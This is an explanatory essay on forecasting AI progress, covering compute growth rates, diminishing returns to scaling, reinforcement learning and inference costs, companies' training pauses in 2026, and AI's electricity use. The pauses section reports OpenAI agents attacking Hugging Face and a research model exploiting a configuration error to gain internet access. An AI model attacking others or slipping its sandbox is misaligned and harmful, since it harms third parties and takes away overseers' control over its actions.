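Even if growth stays exponential, a forecaster has to choose a rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by 1,024 and fivefold growth by 3,125. Over ten years, the faster rate produces more than nine times as much compute as the slower one.

The same error looks much smaller when expressed as time. At fivefold annual growth, compute reaches 1,024 times its starting level after 4.3 years instead of five, about eight months sooner. So extrapolation can give a useful date for a milestone even when it gives a poor estimate of a quantity in a particular year. This helps someone who wants to know roughly when a certain amount of compute will be available, but not a utility deciding how many power lines to build for 2030, which needs the estimate for that year.

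### Chains of uncertain links

The boldest forecasts depend on several trends continuing at once. Suppose a forecast requires AI revenue to keep growing quickly, investors to pay for much larger clusters, and suppliers to provide the power. If each has a 70% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

Revenue growth, investment and power aren't independent, though. Fast revenue growth makes investors more willing to pay, and well-funded companies can outbid others for turbines and grid connections. Suppose each of the three has a 70% chance overall, but investment has an 85% chance if revenue grows quickly, and power has a 90% chance if both of the others work out. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9, or 54%. It would be 70% if one underlying cause decided all three, and 10% if no two of them ever failed together.

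Estimates of quantities have the same problem. If a forecaster multiplies three numbers that could each be too high or too low by a factor of two, and all three errors go the same way, the result is off by a factor of eight. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical combined error is a factor of about 3.3. Errors can also offset each other systematically. If chips turn out more efficient than expected, each one needs less power, but companies may buy more of them.

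A long chain is therefore a reason for caution, but multiplying separate guesses can make a forecast look much less likely than it is. The multiplication also leaves out other routes to the same result. Aschenbrenner, for example, thinks AGI could arrive without the trillion-dollar cluster.

### Diminishing returns to compute

Training compute could grow exactly on trend and still bring smaller improvements. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of text by its loss, where lower is better. In 2020, OpenAI found that loss falls as a small power of training compute *C*:

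loss = k × C^(−0.05)

where *k* is a constant. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, explains how small that power is. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, and another 11% reduction takes ten times as much again. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given result, by about a factor of three a year on the estimate Ord uses, but he argues that they don't change how steeply the cost rises.

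These diminishing returns also applied while AI was improving quickly. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it. By the formula, that would reduce the loss by only about a fifth each time, yet users could see a large improvement. Ord accepts that a model's practical and financial value may rise much faster than its technical score.

Past capability trends therefore already include the effect of diminishing returns, but extrapolating them misleads if compute starts to grow more slowly. The formula gives a 6.7% annual reduction in loss when compute grows fourfold a year, but only 3.4% when it doubles. If investors stopped paying for ever-larger clusters, better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

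### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Ord thinks the newer methods scale even less well. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* starts from a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first model trained to reason at length. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer each problem, its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

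Developers could afford such increases because they started from very little. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning at first adds 1% to the cost of training a model. A tenfold increase brings that to 10%, raising the total cost by only about 9%. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord concluded that xAI's competitors had perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left.

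Developers could still let models think for longer, but that adds to the cost of every use. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a METR chart to compare the cost of AI agents with that of human engineers, dividing what an agent costs to run on a task by the hours a person would need for it. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, compared with $120 for a person. Ord found "moderate evidence" that these hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case METR's trend would move further ahead of what customers could afford. He acknowledged that he had few models to compare and that the chart might overstate OpenAI's prices. Writing in 2026, he expected a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onwards, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't refute him.

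Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. High costs would then delay the use of new abilities by a year or two rather than prevent it.

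Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. A better training algorithm can also make the slope much steeper. But Epoch's own figures may be too optimistic, because small, cheap models tend to do better on tests than in real use.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenges Ord's cost trend. It found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen across successive leading models, and that time horizons would still double about every three months if AI were allowed only one thirty-second of what a person would cost. If that is right, higher spending per task doesn't explain METR's trend. Ord's argument about the cost of further reinforcement learning could still be correct, because Redwood's result concerns the cost of using models rather than training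 them.

### When companies choose to pause

Compute grows only as long as companies keep choosing to buy more of it. Epoch AI lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI might depart from its trend. In 2026, two leading companies slowed down for safety and security reasons.

After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Other research continued. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October,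 after the company tightened its security and blocked internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. In an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help build its successors, though Amodei had recommended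 60 to 90 days.

A single delay has little effect on a forecast for 2030. If compute grows fourfold a year, a six-week delay leaves it about 15% lower on any later date. A delay that recurs with every model has a much larger effect. Suppose a company produces a new model every four months, and each 14-day wait holds up all its work. Its compute would then grow about 500-fold in five years instead of 1,024-fold. With 60-day waits, it would grow only about 100-fold. In practice, work that doesn't depend on the new model can continue during the wait, so the effect should be smaller.

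Competition limits how far one company's pause can slow the field. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival can soon overtake a company that stops. This supports the forecasters who expect the trend to continue. But the companies may pause more often if more capable models cause more serious incidents, and a joint agreement to slow down would remove much of the competitive pressure. Forecasters can learn little about either possibility from past growth rates, because the leading companies had seldom paused before 2026.

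### The internet and the power grid

Forecasters have been wrong about computing and electricity before. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that the digital economy could use half the grid's power within ten years. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the inputs and found the estimate for the internet about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed, for example, that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. In 2010, US data centres used only about 2% of the country's electricity.

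Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. Computing had grown by about 26% a year and energy efficiency by about 25%, so the two almost cancelled out. A forecaster who predicted the growth in computing perfectly but ignored efficiency would have expected about six times the electricity use that occurred.

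Some of those savings were hard to repeat. Companies had moved work from half-idle servers in their own offices to busy cloud data centres, and operators had cut the energy spent on cooling. US data centres used about 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023.

Because of AI, efficiency gains no longer offset the growth in computing. AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while chips become only about 40% more energy-efficient. The starting point for forecasts is also better established than in 1999, because analysts can count chip shipments and watch construction by satellite. But efficiency gains could offset growth again. If growth in AI computing capacity fell to about 40% a year and chips kept improving at their present rate, the power AI needs would stop rising.

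### A forecast that depends on its multipliers

A detailed forecast still depends on assumptions. Chen, Gao and Zou (2026), in *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, forecast that AI will use from 7 to 1,436 TWh in 2030, depending on the scenario. They began with 26 AI models whose training energy they could estimate, and found how that energy rises with a model's size. They then made assumptions about how fast models will grow, how much hardware will improve and how many leading models developers will train each year. They assumed 20 such models a year in the highest scenario and five in the lowest, which alone accounts for a fourfold difference between the two forecasts.

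Further assumptions have an even larger effect on the totals. To get from training energy to all of AI's electricity use, the model calculates

total = training energy × (1 + 50) × 1.3 × 10

The 50 means running models takes 50 times as much energy as training them. The 1.3 covers cooling and other overheads in data centres, and the 10 covers energy used elsewhere, outside the computing equipment. Together they multiply training energy by 663. In the highest scenario, training uses only about 2 TWh, and the rest of the total comes from the multipliers.

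Chen and colleagues varied two of these multipliers in their moderate scenario, which gives 134 TWh. With a ratio of 20 for running models and a factor of 5 for energy used elsewhere, the result fell to 27.6 TWh. With values of 100 and 20, it rose to 530.4 TWh. Both calculations used the same relationship fitted to the 26 models. They warn against relying on any single figure and recommend a range of scenarios.

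Comparing the results with current electricity use helps narrow that range. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025. Three of the four scenarios put AI's total for 2030 below that, at 7, 24 and 134 TWh, even though these totals include energy used outside data centres. For any of the three to be right, AI's electricity use would have to fall by 2030, yet companies are still adding gigawatts of capacity.
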